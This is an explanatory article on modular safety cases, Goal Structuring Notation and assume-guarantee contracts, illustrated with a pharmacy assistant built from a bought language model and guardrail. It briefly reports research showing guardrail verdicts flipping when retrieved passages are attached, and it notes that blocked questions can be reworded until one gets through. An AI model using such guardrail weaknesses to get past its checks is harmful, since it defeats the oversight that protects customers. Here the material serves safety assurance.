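# Modular safety cases and assume-guarantee contracts for AI components

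## Safety cases, components and the integrator's problem

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices, often because a regulator will not certify the system without one. Most such systems contain parts that somebody else made. A modular safety case is divided in the same way, with a separate argument for each part that holds only under stated assumptions about the part's surroundings. Whoever builds the whole system has to join these arguments together. Assume-guarantee contracts, which come from computer science, are a precise way to state these conditional claims.

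*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, health care and high-rise buildings among the fields that adopted them later. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models dates from about 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them one of its research agendas.

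### What a safety case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact people can trust, such as test results or operating data. The argument is the reasoning that shows how the evidence supports the claim.

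A safety case must specify the setting in which the system is claimed to be safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, requires a valid case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A crane that is safe on concrete may topple on sand, so evidence from concrete alone can't establish that it is safe on sand.

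Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York that dates from the early 1990s. The reference for it is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. To illustrate GSN's elements with a very small argument, suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its electric kettle will not catch fire if somebody switches it on empty.

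- The **goal**, in a rectangle, is the claim: "The kettle does not catch fire when it is empty and switched on."
- A **context** attached to the goal limits its scope: "Household use on a 230-volt supply."
- The **strategy**, in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning: "Argue over the two devices that cut the power."
- Two smaller goals hang below the strategy. One is that the thermostat cuts the power when the base overheats, and the other is that a thermal fuse melts and cuts the power if the thermostat sticks.
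- Under each smaller goal a circle refers to the **evidence**, for which the GSN term is "solution". Here the circles point to a report on 500 dry-boil tests and to the fuse maker's data sheet.
- An oval with a J holds a **justification**, which explains why the author chose this line of reasoning: "The trade's safety rules accept two independent cut-offs."
- An oval with an A holds an **assumption**: "No single fault disables both devices."

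Solid arrowheads mark support, and hollow ones mark context. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and an assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath it. The kettle argument therefore depends on an assumption for which it offers no evidence. Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, as SCSC also says, but it lets critics point to the part they dispute.

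### Providers, integrators and the duty to discharge

The kettle's fuse came from another firm. In its data sheet, the firm promises that the fuse melts within ten seconds once the metal beside it reaches 180 °C, and notes in small print that it timed this with the fuse clamped flat against the metal. The data sheet is accurate, but in the kettle a plastic bracket holds the fuse two millimetres away from the metal, so the fuse warms up late and melts only after the plastic has caught fire.

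The fuse is a *component*, a part supplied with its own claims, and its maker is the *provider*. The kettle maker is the *integrator*, which builds the product from components and is responsible for the whole product. The fuse's *environment* is everything outside it, including the bracket, the thermostat and the person who forgot to fill the kettle. The ten-second promise is a *guarantee*, the clamping is an *assumption*, and together they make a *contract*.

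To *discharge* an assumption is to show, with evidence, that it holds in a particular system. For the fuse, a drawing of the mounting and regular inspections on the production line might be enough. The fuse maker cannot discharge the assumption because it has never seen the kettle. Adelard, which develops the safety-case software ASCE, notes in its explanation of GSN that an explicit assumption can mark a claim that another party has to resolve. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS, suggests recording interactions between systems with separate safety cases as assumptions, so that the argument for system A relies on a stated condition about system B.

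Somebody then has to deal with the condition. Under ASEMS, where sub-systems have their own safety cases, the project should reconcile them with the case for the whole system, partly to show that their assumptions "have been properly addressed". ASEMS also lists practical questions for a project that goes ahead with limits on how people may use the system: how those who need to know about the limits will hear of them, how anyone will enforce them, and whether several limits might interact in a way that makes the system less safe. An integrator that buys several components, each with its own conditions, faces all of these questions at once.

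Health care in England already divides the work this way. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a standard called DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to share its clinical safety case report with the organisation that deploys the system. The report covers the risks, the controls inside the product, and "transferred" controls that the deploying organisation must put in place. A second standard, DCB0160, requires that organisation to assess the system in its own setting and look for local risks. The details may change, since NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* has opened both standards to consultation.

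### A pharmacy chain builds an assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines, such as how much to take, how often, and what not to combine. It buys a general-purpose language model, the base model, from one company and a guardrail, a classifier that screens both questions and answers, from another. The chain writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's text, and puts the assistant behind its existing customer login. It has to defend the claim that the assistant rarely recommends a dangerous dose.

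The chain could ignore its suppliers' claims and test the finished product. Suppose "rarely" means in fewer than one answer in 10,000. To claim that rate with 95% confidence, the chain needs about 30,000 answers without a single dangerous one, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still produce no dangerous answers in 30,000 about 5% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is roughly 0.05). The questions must also be a random sample of those that customers will ask. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each answer, the checking takes 1,000 hours. After a change to the model, the old count proves nothing about the new version. The chain may not control when that happens, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, outside companies maintain many of the models on which applications depend, and these models can change without notice.

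The pharmacy chain also cannot produce some of the evidence itself, however much it spends. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the test aircraft not crashing is only one step in the safety argument. The base model's maker knows what went into the training data, what it filtered out and which faults it found and fixed, while the chain sees only the model's answers. If the chain wants an argument based on how the model was built, it has to get that argument from the provider.

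Feakins and colleagues, however, are wary of dividing safety cases into parts. They object to a proposal for a separate case about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They argue that the stages of development affect one another and that a safety case is valuable because it covers the whole system. This is a good objection to the view that component cases add up to a system case by themselves. It is weaker against an integrator that treats the supplier's argument, with its conditions, as one input and still makes the case for the whole system.

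Real integrators have a more basic difficulty because they have no component safety cases to reuse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers of frontier models do not currently give their customers such cases. The closest example they found was a case Google DeepMind made for use inside Google, where the developer could rely on its own oversight of the model. As they put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The pharmacy chain is therefore better off than actual buyers, since both its suppliers provide sound safety arguments.

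### True in the laboratory, false in the product

The chain can fail even when the arguments are sound, as it did with the fuse and the kettle. One cause is the other software in the product. Many applications use retrieval, which means they look up documents that seem relevant and paste them in beside the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five guardrails judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The questions were just as harmful with the passages attached, but the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for Llama Guard 4, the least steady guardrail. On average, 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged models' answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. A single passage was enough to cause most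 of the effect.

The flip rate measures how often a guardrail's judgment changes, not how often it is wrong, and these guardrails are no longer new. Still, a provider that had tested any of them on questions without retrieved documents would have published a figure that did not hold in an application with retrieval. The integrator can avoid this problem by passing the guardrail only the question and the answer, but it will only do so if someone has told it that including the documents can change the guardrail's judgment.

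The safety of base models changes in the same way when their users add retrieval. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that many questions that drew unsafe answers without retrieval still did with it, and that other questions began to. The models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same, with Google's Gemma as the outlier. A buyer could therefore use laboratory results to choose between models, but not to learn how often the chosen model would give unsafe answers in the buyer's product.

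The largest gap comes from people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and those without the models did better than that.

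The transcripts partly explain this. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of what the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. When a model suggested the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing information. Still, the 94.9% figure, though accurate, depends on the assumption that the model receives all the relevant information. Ordinary use can break that assumption, as when a pharmacy customer asks about a painkiller and forgets to mention a kidney problem.

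### What the pharmacy's suppliers might assume

The maker of the base model might make its safety claim on these assumptions:

- Customers write in a language in which the maker has tested the model.
- The question includes the facts on which a dose depends, such as the patient's age, weight and other medicines.
- The person asking is an adult who wants a safe answer.
- The system prompt does not tell the model to drop its cautions.
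- The chain runs the same version of the model, with the same settings, as the maker tested.

The maker of the guardrail might assume the following:

- Every answer passes through the guardrail before the customer sees it.
- The guardrail receives the question and the answer with no other documents attached.
- The answers resemble those of the models on which the maker tested the guardrail.
- A dangerous answer looks dangerous on its face, so that the guardrail need not know that this customer weighs 40 kilograms.
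- Nobody can keep rewording a blocked question until a version gets through.

The assumptions differ in how precisely anyone can state them and how easily the pharmacy chain can show that they hold. The chain's engineers could probably check the version number in a few hours. The login is harder to rely on because it can establish that an adult opened the account but not who is holding the phone. For the facts that a dose depends on, the chain would have to show something about what thousands of strangers will remember to type, and it is not obvious how to state that precisely.

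## What an assume-guarantee contract says

The pharmacy's two lists of assumptions are written in ordinary sentences, which do not show which assumptions one supplier meets for the other and which the pharmacy chain must meet itself. Assume-guarantee contracts express each supplier's claim in a form that lets the chain calculate this. The main reference for the theory is *Contracts for System Design* (2018) by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, a monograph written with cars and aircraft in mind, where one manufacturer assembles subsystems from many suppliers. According to the monograph, a recurring cause of rework between these companies is a specification that does not fully describe the conditions of use.

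### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A *behaviour* is a complete record of what happens at a system's inputs and outputs in one run. For a car's brakes it would be a history of pedal positions and pressures over time. For the pharmacy assistant, a much smaller record will do. Take a single question about a dose, and note whether it is in English and whether it concerns a restricted drug such as morphine, which the chain leaves to its pharmacists. Then note what became of it. That gives twelve possible behaviours, numbered here for reference:

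| The customer's question | Guardrail blocks it | Guardrail passes it, model gives the label dose | Guardrail passes it, model gives another dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, restricted drug | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| English, other drug | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Another language, restricted drug | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Another language, other drug | 10 | 11 | 12 |

A contract is a pair C = (A, G). The assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the environment does what the component needs. The guarantee G is the set of behaviours in which the component does what its maker promises. Suppose the guardrail's maker promises that it will block dosing requests for restricted drugs if the text is English. The assumption A₁ is the top two rows, behaviours 1 to 6. The guarantee G₁ is everything except 2, 3, 8 and 9, the behaviours in which a restricted request gets past the guardrail.

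A component is a set of behaviours too, usually written M. It contains everything that can happen with that component in place, including variations that the component does not control, such as the customer's language. The component meets its contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside", ∪ means "or", and ¬A is all behaviours outside A. The formula means that in every behaviour of the component, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, also write it as M ∩ A ⊆ G, where ∩ means "and". That is, every behaviour of the component that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. An environment is *valid* for the contract if all its behaviours lie in A.

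A guardrail that blocks restricted requests in English and passes everything else has behaviours 1, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12. Of these, only 1, 5 and 6 satisfy the assumption, and all three are in G₁, so the guardrail meets its contract. In behaviours 8 and 9 it passes a restricted request, but the contract allows this because the text is not in English.

A guardrail that blocks every question also meets this contract, but it would make the assistant useless. To rule it out, the chain needs a second contract under which the guardrail passes questions about other drugs. Benveniste and colleagues call joining two contracts on the same component *conjunction*, and distinguish it from composition, which joins contracts on different components.

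### Two older meanings of "contract"

Programmers used contracts for decades before anyone applied them to cars. In Design by Contract, which Bertrand Meyer popularised, each routine in a program has a precondition, which the calling program must ensure, and a postcondition, which the routine must ensure in return. A routine that converts milligrams into tablets might have the precondition that the tablet strength is above zero, and the postcondition that the tablets add up to no more than the prescribed dose. *Building bug-free O-O software*, Eiffel Software's introduction to the method, describes these as "mutual obligations". The precondition applies when the routine starts and the postcondition when it finishes, which is enough for a program that does one thing at a time.

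When several programs run at once and share variables, one program can change a number while another is halfway through using it. Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee reasoning deals with this interference. For example, two tills might update the same stock count during the day. Each till relies on the other never to raise the count while it is working, and guarantees never to raise it itself.

Assume-guarantee contracts apply to whole histories of behaviour, whether a program, a valve or a driver produces them. Westman and Nyberg (2018) say that work in a European project called SPEEDS extended contracts from specifying software to designing whole systems. The 2018 monograph devotes a chapter to the close connection between rely-guarantee reasoning and assume-guarantee contracts. But a company that has preconditions on its function calls does not automatically have a contract about what its customers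 type.

### When the assumption is false

Suppose that all of the chain's customers write in Polish and that the guardrail lets every request for morphine through. The guardrail still meets its contract, because none of these behaviours lies in A₁. Logicians say that such a contract holds *vacuously*. The statement "If the text is English, the guardrail blocks it" is true of every Polish text because the text doesn't meet the condition.

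If A is empty, no behaviour satisfies the assumption, so every component meets the contract, including one that does nothing. The 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues gives this as the weakest of all contracts. A contract is *compatible* if at least one valid environment exists, which means that A is not empty. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) test contracts over an AI agent's tool calls for compatibility, and their monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee.

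The compatibility test rules out only impossible assumptions, so it misses those that are possible but untrue. "No customer tries to trick the model" passes because honest customers exist. A provider that adds this assumption makes its contract easier to meet and leaves the chain without a promise about the customers it worries about most.

The 2018 monograph by Benveniste and colleagues defines a contract, in its most general form, as a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments. Showing that a component meets its contract therefore establishes only that it is a correct implementation. The chain needs a correct guardrail that is also used in a legal environment.

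### Refinement: when one contract can replace another

When a supplier releases a new version, the chain wants to check whether its old argument still holds without redoing all the work. The theory has a relation for this called refinement, but the chain has to resolve a wording problem before it can use it.

Suppose another maker offers a guardrail with the promise "It blocks English requests about restricted drugs" and no assumption. Then A contains all twelve behaviours, and G contains all except 2 and 3. A guardrail meets this contract exactly when it meets the original one, which also excused behaviours 8 and 9, even though the two guarantees as written are different sets.

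*Saturation* removes the difference by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, which adds to the guarantee every behaviour in which the assumption fails. The original guardrail contract then has the guarantee "all except 2 and 3", the same as the other contract. Exactly the same components meet a contract before and after saturation, but the test for meeting it shortens to M ⊆ G. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) includes saturation in its definition of a contract, so every behaviour must lie in the assumption, the guarantee, or both.

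For saturated contracts, C′ = (A′, G′) *refines* C = (A, G) when

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

The new contract C′ allows every environment that the old contract C allowed, so the integrator has no new assumption to discharge. Its guarantee G′ allows no behaviour that the old guarantee G ruled out, so every component that meets C′ also meets C.

A guardrail that blocks restricted requests in every language would refine the old contract, because its assumption covers all twelve behaviours and its guarantee excludes 8 and 9 as well as 2 and 3. A version that catches more disguised requests but works only on texts of under 500 characters would not refine it, even if it were better on average. The chain would have to show that its customers' questions stay under that limit, which the old contract did not require.

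### Composition: what is left for the integrator

The base model's maker promises that the model gives label doses if no request about a restricted drug reaches it. The assumption A₂ contains every behaviour except 2, 3, 8 and 9. The guardrail's guarantee originally excluded the same four behaviours, which is why the chain bought a guardrail. The model's guarantee, as written, excludes the four behaviours in the last column, where the model gives some other dose. After saturation it excludes only 6 and 12, because in 3 and 9 a restricted request has reached the model and the promise doesn't apply.

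*Composition* turns two saturated contracts into one contract for the joined system:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The formula for G means that the system's behaviours must satisfy both components' guarantees. The formula for A means that a behaviour satisfies the system's assumption if it satisfies both components' assumptions or breaks at least one component's guarantee. Behaviours that break a guarantee are included because they cannot occur while both components meet their contracts, so the integrator need not require the environment to prevent them. One component's guarantee can therefore discharge another's assumption.

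The pharmacy's sets come out as follows:

| | Guardrail | Model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 1 to 6 | 1, 4 to 7, 10 to 12 | 1 to 6, and 12 |
| Saturated guarantee | all except 2 and 3 | all except 6 and 12 | all except 2, 3, 6 and 12 |

The combined assumption contains the behaviours that satisfy both assumptions (1, 4, 5 and 6) and those that break a guarantee (2, 3, 6 and 12). Behaviours 2 and 3 violate the model's assumption, because in both a restricted request reaches the model. They are still in the combined assumption because a guardrail that meets its contract never lets them happen. So as long as the text is English, no one has to show anything about restricted requests to meet the combined assumption.

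No component does the same for the language. Behaviours 7 to 11 all lie outside the combined assumption, A. Behaviour 12 lies inside it only because a model that meets its contract never produces it. Customers choose the language and the drug, but not what the guardrail and the model then do. An environment in which some customers write in Polish therefore contains whole rows of the first table, and each of the bottom two rows includes behaviours outside A. The only valid environments are those in which customers write in English, so "Users write in English" remains as an assumption of the whole chain and still has to be discharged.

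If the chain ignores it, nobody else is at fault. The guardrail described earlier passes everything that is not in English. If it is joined to a model that gives label doses for ordinary drugs and wrong doses for restricted ones, the system can do only what both components allow, which leaves behaviours 1, 5, 9 and 11. In behaviour 9, a customer asks in Polish about morphine, the guardrail passes the question, and the model gets the dose wrong, although both suppliers have met their contracts.

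The chain could put a language detector in front of the guardrail and reject everything that is not in English. That might well be sensible, but the detector would be a third component with its own contract, and its maker would have assumptions about short texts and customers who mix two languages in a sentence.

Composition works because if M₁ lies inside G₁ and M₂ lies inside G₂, then whatever both components allow lies inside both guarantees. The formula for A takes more justification. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) derives it from the requirement that each component, together with the outside environment, must be a valid environment for the other. Composition gives the strongest contract that satisfies this requirement and that the joined system meets. The same paper states that composition respects refinement, so if the chain replaces the guardrail with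 one whose contract refines the old guardrail's contract, the new combined contract refines the old combined contract. The practical attraction of the scheme is that the chain can keep its system argument and check only the part that changed. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) formalises refinement and composition so that a computer can check the proofs.

How a supplier words its contract affects the integrator's work, even when the product stays the same. Suppose the guardrail's maker adopts its rival's wording and promises, with no assumption, to block English requests about restricted drugs. The combined assumption then excludes only behaviours 8 and 9, so the chain has to show only that nobody asks about restricted drugs in another language, not that everybody writes in English. The original wording needlessly excluded harmless requests, such as a customer asking about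 paracetamol in Polish.

The description so far treats a promise as either kept or broken. A real guardrail will miss some restricted requests in good English, so its maker could not honestly offer the contract above. The maker would need a contract with probabilities, and *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) provides one framework for such contracts.

### When two components rely on each other

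Customers usually ask more than one question, so, setting language aside, suppose the guardrail reads the whole conversation so far, including the model's answers. The guardrail's maker has found that it judges badly once restricted doses are under discussion. The maker therefore promises that the guardrail blocks every restricted request, assuming that the model does not discuss restricted doses. The model's maker promises that the model does not discuss restricted doses, assuming that the guardrail blocks every restricted request.

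Each supplier now promises exactly what the other assumes, but this does not discharge the assumptions, because both contracts can hold while both promises fail. Suppose the guardrail lets a morphine request through and the model answers it. Each component's assumption is then false, so each contract holds vacuously.

The composition formula does not support the mistaken inference from "each promise supports the other" to "both are true". Write P for the guardrail's promise and Q for the model's. The saturated guarantees are P ∪ ¬Q and Q ∪ ¬P, and a behaviour satisfies both exactly when the two promises either both hold or both fail. The combined assumption is P ∪ Q, so the argument for the chain would have to establish that at least one promise holds, which the chain's customers cannot do.

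Sometimes, though, the inference is valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to explain the difference between valid and invalid cases. One program controls a variable c and the other controls d. Both variables start at 0, and each program does nothing but repeatedly copy the other's variable into its own.

Suppose each program guarantees that its variable is always 0, assuming that the other variable is always 0. Both guarantees hold. Now suppose each program instead guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1, assuming that the other variable eventually becomes 1. Each program meets this contract too, because it would copy the other's 1. But neither variable ever becomes 1, because each program has only a 0 to copy.

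The two cases differ in how a promise can fail. If c stops being 0, it does so at a particular moment, and one of the programs must be the first to change its variable. That program would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract forbids, so neither can go first. "Eventually 1" has no such moment of failure, and Abadi and Lamport call violations of it "sins of omission". A property that can fail only at a definite instant is called a *safety property*, a technical term that has nothing to do with danger. In this sense, "The model never gives a wrong dose" is a safety property, but "The assistant eventually refers the customer to a pharmacist" is not, even if the customer's safety depends on it.

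For safety properties, induction over time steps makes the circular reasoning valid. The idea goes back to *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981), which studied programs that communicate only by sending messages. A component must keep its guarantee through the current step if its environment has kept the assumption through the previous step. The first step has no previous step, so the component must keep its guarantee there unconditionally.

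In the pharmacy example, the argument follows the conversation in order. When the guardrail screens the first question, the model has not yet answered anything, so the guardrail's assumption holds and the guardrail blocks the question if it concerns a restricted drug. No restricted request has therefore reached the model when it answers, so it does not discuss restricted doses. This means the guardrail's assumption still holds when the second question arrives, and the same reasoning applies to that question and each later one. The argument is no longer circular because each component relies only on what has already happened.

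This repair requires more of a contract than the formula M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A does. Suppose the contract about English treats an entire conversation as one behaviour. A customer asks about morphine in English in her second question, and the guardrail wrongly lets it through. In her fifth question she switches to Polish. "The customer writes in English" is now false of the conversation as a whole, so the conversation lies in ¬A and the guardrail has met its contract, even though it failed three questions before the assumption did. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, used the plain "if the assumption, then the guarantee" form and needed extra machinery to exclude such cases. Their 1995 paper replaced it with a stricter rule, under which the guarantee must stay true for "at least one step longer" than the assumption. Under this rule the guardrail is in breach from the second question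 onwards. Anyone writing a contract for a chat assistant would want the stricter rule, because customers can change language, subject or intention at any time.

Another way to deal with circular reasoning is to forbid it. *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019), which applies contracts to trucks, requires that no path through a system's assumptions and guarantees lead back to its starting point. Each assumption must follow from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the system as a whole, as "users write in English" does here. The rule is easy to check and may be less restrictive than it seems. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that, for the circular proof rules it defines, one can efficiently turn a circular proof into a non-circular one.

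The pharmacy chain could use either method, but with induction it would need to check that the model has not yet answered anything when a conversation starts, because the argument begins from that assumption. If the assistant remembers customers and loads a summary of last week's chat, earlier answers are already present when the first question arrives. The first step then needs its own evidence, which neither supplier can provide because the chain turned the memory on.

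## Joining component arguments into a system argument

The pharmacy chain can use the composition formula to find which assumptions it still has to discharge. But the formula works on sets of behaviours, while suppliers deliver documents containing claims, reasoning and test reports. The chain has to join these into one argument that a reviewer can follow. Aviation engineers have worked on this since the early 2000s with modular GSN, an extension of the diagram language for safety arguments. A newer method from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses assume-guarantee contracts to determine which pieces the joined argument needs.

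### Modules, public goals and away goals

Tim Kelly of the University of York defined the modular extensions to GSN in a 2001 report. A *module* is a self-contained part of a safety argument, with its own goals, strategies and evidence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, explain the extensions with a system that has three safety-related functions, A, B and C. The main module's top goal is that the system is acceptably safe, and its strategy is to argue over the functions one at a time. Its author can leave parts of the work to other modules, and GSN has a symbol for each way of doing so:

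- A **public goal** is a goal that other modules can see and use. The top goal here is public, while goals that are only internal detail stay private.
- An **away goal** is a reference to one particular goal that another module states and supports. "Function B operation is acceptably safe" is an away goal. So is "All functions are independent", on which the strategy relies, because arguing function by function proves little if a fault in A can disable B.
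- A **module reference** names the module that will support a goal, but not which goal inside it will do so. Function A has one of these.
- An **undeveloped goal**, with a diamond underneath, has no support yet. Function C is still at this stage.

Each module also has an interface, which lists the goals the module supports, the goals that need outside support, and the context and evidence that others may rely on. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a module can have several interfaces for different readers, which helps a supplier protect its intellectual property. For example, a guardrail's maker could show the pharmacy chain the guardrail's claims and conditions, but show only a regulator how it trained the classifier. Two modules may also support each other, as long as the support is not circular.

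To join two modules, the integrator matches a goal that needs support in one with a public goal in the other, and records the match. Kelly called this record a safety case contract, and its present form is the GSN contract module. A GSN contract module is an argument that one module's claim is enough to support another's, whereas an assume-guarantee contract is a conditional claim about one component. The guardrail's maker can therefore write an assume-guarantee contract before it has any customers, but nobody can write a GSN contract module until there are two claims to connect. The guardrail can also break its assume-guarantee contract by letting a request through, while a GSN contract module can fail only if its reasoning is bad.

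### What the avionics companies found

The Industrial Avionics Working Group is a consortium of aerospace companies, including BAE Systems, General Dynamics UK and Westland Helicopters. In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence paid it to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. Fenn and colleagues, who represented the group, report that the engineers had trouble recording how the modules fitted together.

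Kelly had proposed a table for each match, listing the modules involved, the pairs of matched goals, the context and evidence that the engineers judged consistent, and the cross-references that the match resolved. The engineers were unsure what the table should cover and found it hard to fit everything in. It had room for the two goals but not for the sometimes complicated reasoning that connected them. The tables were also separate from the diagrams, so readers of the argument could not see where the links were.

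The diagram symbols did not solve this problem. An undeveloped goal looks the same whether another module supports it or its author has not finished it. A module reference shows where the support comes from, but the author must choose the supporting module in advance and edit the argument if that choice changes.

The group wrote each link as its own small GSN argument. In its example, the module about the aircraft's applications needs support for the claim that the computing architecture prevents undesired communications between them. The goal stating this claim refers to a GSN contract module, "Contract Z". Inside Contract Z, an away goal repeats the claim, and a second away goal points to the architecture module's claim about partitioning (keeping programs apart on a shared computer). Between them are a strategy and a justification. If the supporting argument changes, the engineers rewrite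 Contract Z and do not change the applications module.

In the example, a context lower down in the architecture module limits the partitioning claim to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who compared only the two headline claims would miss this limit and might rely on the claim for a program in a third partition. The GSN contract module therefore has to include the limits stated below the supporting goal as well as those above it.

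Kelly had asked engineers to show that the contexts of the joined modules were consistent. The group found this extremely difficult in practice, because modules from different fields describe different things. The architecture module might refer to modes of the operating system that the engineers writing the applications module know nothing about. The group replaced the requirement with a more usable one. The supporting claim must satisfy the supported claim within the supported claim's context, and both contexts must be able to be true at once. Fenn and colleagues still list the compatibility of contexts as an issue that needs more work.

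Version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) standard, from 2021, includes contract modules and adds symbols for repeating another module's assumptions inside them. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's sample, two modules each give partial support to a goal in a third, and the claim that their contexts are consistent refers to a separate argument. The notation shows that this argument is needed but provides no method for writing it.

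### From contracts to a list of arguments

Modular GSN lets engineers draw the parts of a system argument but doesn't determine which parts they need. Nešić and colleagues derive the necessary parts from contracts. They automate this because the truck maker Scania describes its vehicles with more than 40,000 yes-or-no features, and nobody can write a separate safety case for every combination a customer might order.

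Their derivation rests on a theorem that the whole system satisfies its contract if three conditions hold. First, every component that has no parts of its own must satisfy its contract. Second, the assumptions and guarantees must form a complete structure, with a source for each assumption, a supporting guarantee inside the system for each system guarantee, and no loops. Third, each link in the structure must be a true implication, so that whatever satisfies the statement at one end also satisfies the statement at the other.

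The GSN argument has the same structure as the theorem. Its top goal is that the system satisfies its contract in every configuration, and a strategy below it deals with each of the three conditions. The rules then create a goal for every link ("this statement entails that one") and for every basic component ("this component satisfies its contract"), each with a place for evidence. A computer can apply these rules without any truck-specific knowledge.

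The drawback is that engineers who use the resulting argument have to understand contract theory. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) wanted to avoid this in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. Their method builds on the later journal version of the truck work, *Product-line assurance cases from contract-based design* (Gallina, Nešić and Nyberg, 2021). One person who knows the theory draws the structure of contracts, and everyone else receives a template for arguing from specified assumptions to a specified guarantee.

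McGeorge and Glomsrud's example is a system with three components, C1, C2 and C3. Its labels are unrelated to the pharmacy's numbered sets. The system guarantees G1 if A1 and A5 hold. A1 is a condition on the outside world, while A5 is one that something inside the system has to meet. The system, each component and each link have their own argument modules, and the module for a link is called a refinement module. McGeorge and Glomsrud apply "refinement" here to single statements, so G4 refines A5 if A5 holds whenever G4 does.

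| Module | The argument starts from | The argument ends at |
|---|---|---|
| System | A1 and A5 | G1 |
| C1, C2 and C3, one module each | The component's own assumptions | The component's own guarantee |
| Link | A1 | A2, an assumption inside the system |
| Link | G2, the guarantee of C1 | A3, an assumption of C2 |
| Link | The guarantee of C2 | The assumption of C3 |
| Link | G4, the guarantee of C3 | A5 |

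Suppose A1 holds. Then A2 also holds, so C1 and C2 have what they need from outside. C1 provides G2, which gives C2 the rest of what it needs, and C2 provides what C3 needs. C3 therefore provides G4, which implies A5. The system's own module derives G1 from A1 and A5, so only A1 still has to be discharged from outside.

McGeorge and Glomsrud draw the refinement modules with the symbol for a GSN contract module, and warn readers not to confuse these modules with assume-guarantee contracts. In their method, the assume-guarantee contracts determine what each component module must prove and where the links are, and the GSN contract modules hold the arguments for those links.

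### Replacing one component

Suppose the engineers replace C3 with another maker's product whose guarantee differs from the old G4. In the version by Gallina and colleagues, G4 could support the system's guarantee G1 directly. The system's module then had to contain separate arguments from A1 and G4 to G1, so any change to G4 meant reviewing the entire module again.

McGeorge and Glomsrud added A5 to prevent this. The system's module now starts from A5 and does not mention C3 at all. After the replacement, the engineers need:

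- a new module for C3, which shows that the new product meets its own contract;
- a new argument that its guarantee implies A5;
- a new argument that C2's guarantee implies what C3 assumes, if the new product assumes something different.

If the new product fits, the modules for the system, C1 and C2 stay as they are, and so do the other two links. Avoiding that rework is the method's intended benefit. If the product's guarantee is too weak to imply A5, the engineers must find a different product or reopen the system's module. If the product assumes something that no other component provides, that assumption becomes a new condition on the whole system.

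### The pharmacy's argument in the same form

The pharmacy's assistant has two bought components, so its argument needs six modules. To keep them short, the promises here are again absolute:

| Module | The argument starts from | The argument ends at | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | The text it screens is in English | It blocks every dosing request about a restricted drug | Guardrail's maker |
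| Base model | No request about a restricted drug reaches it | Every dose it gives is the label dose | Model's maker |
| Assistant | Customers write in English, and every dose on the screen is the label dose | The assistant never recommends a dangerous dose | Pharmacy chain |
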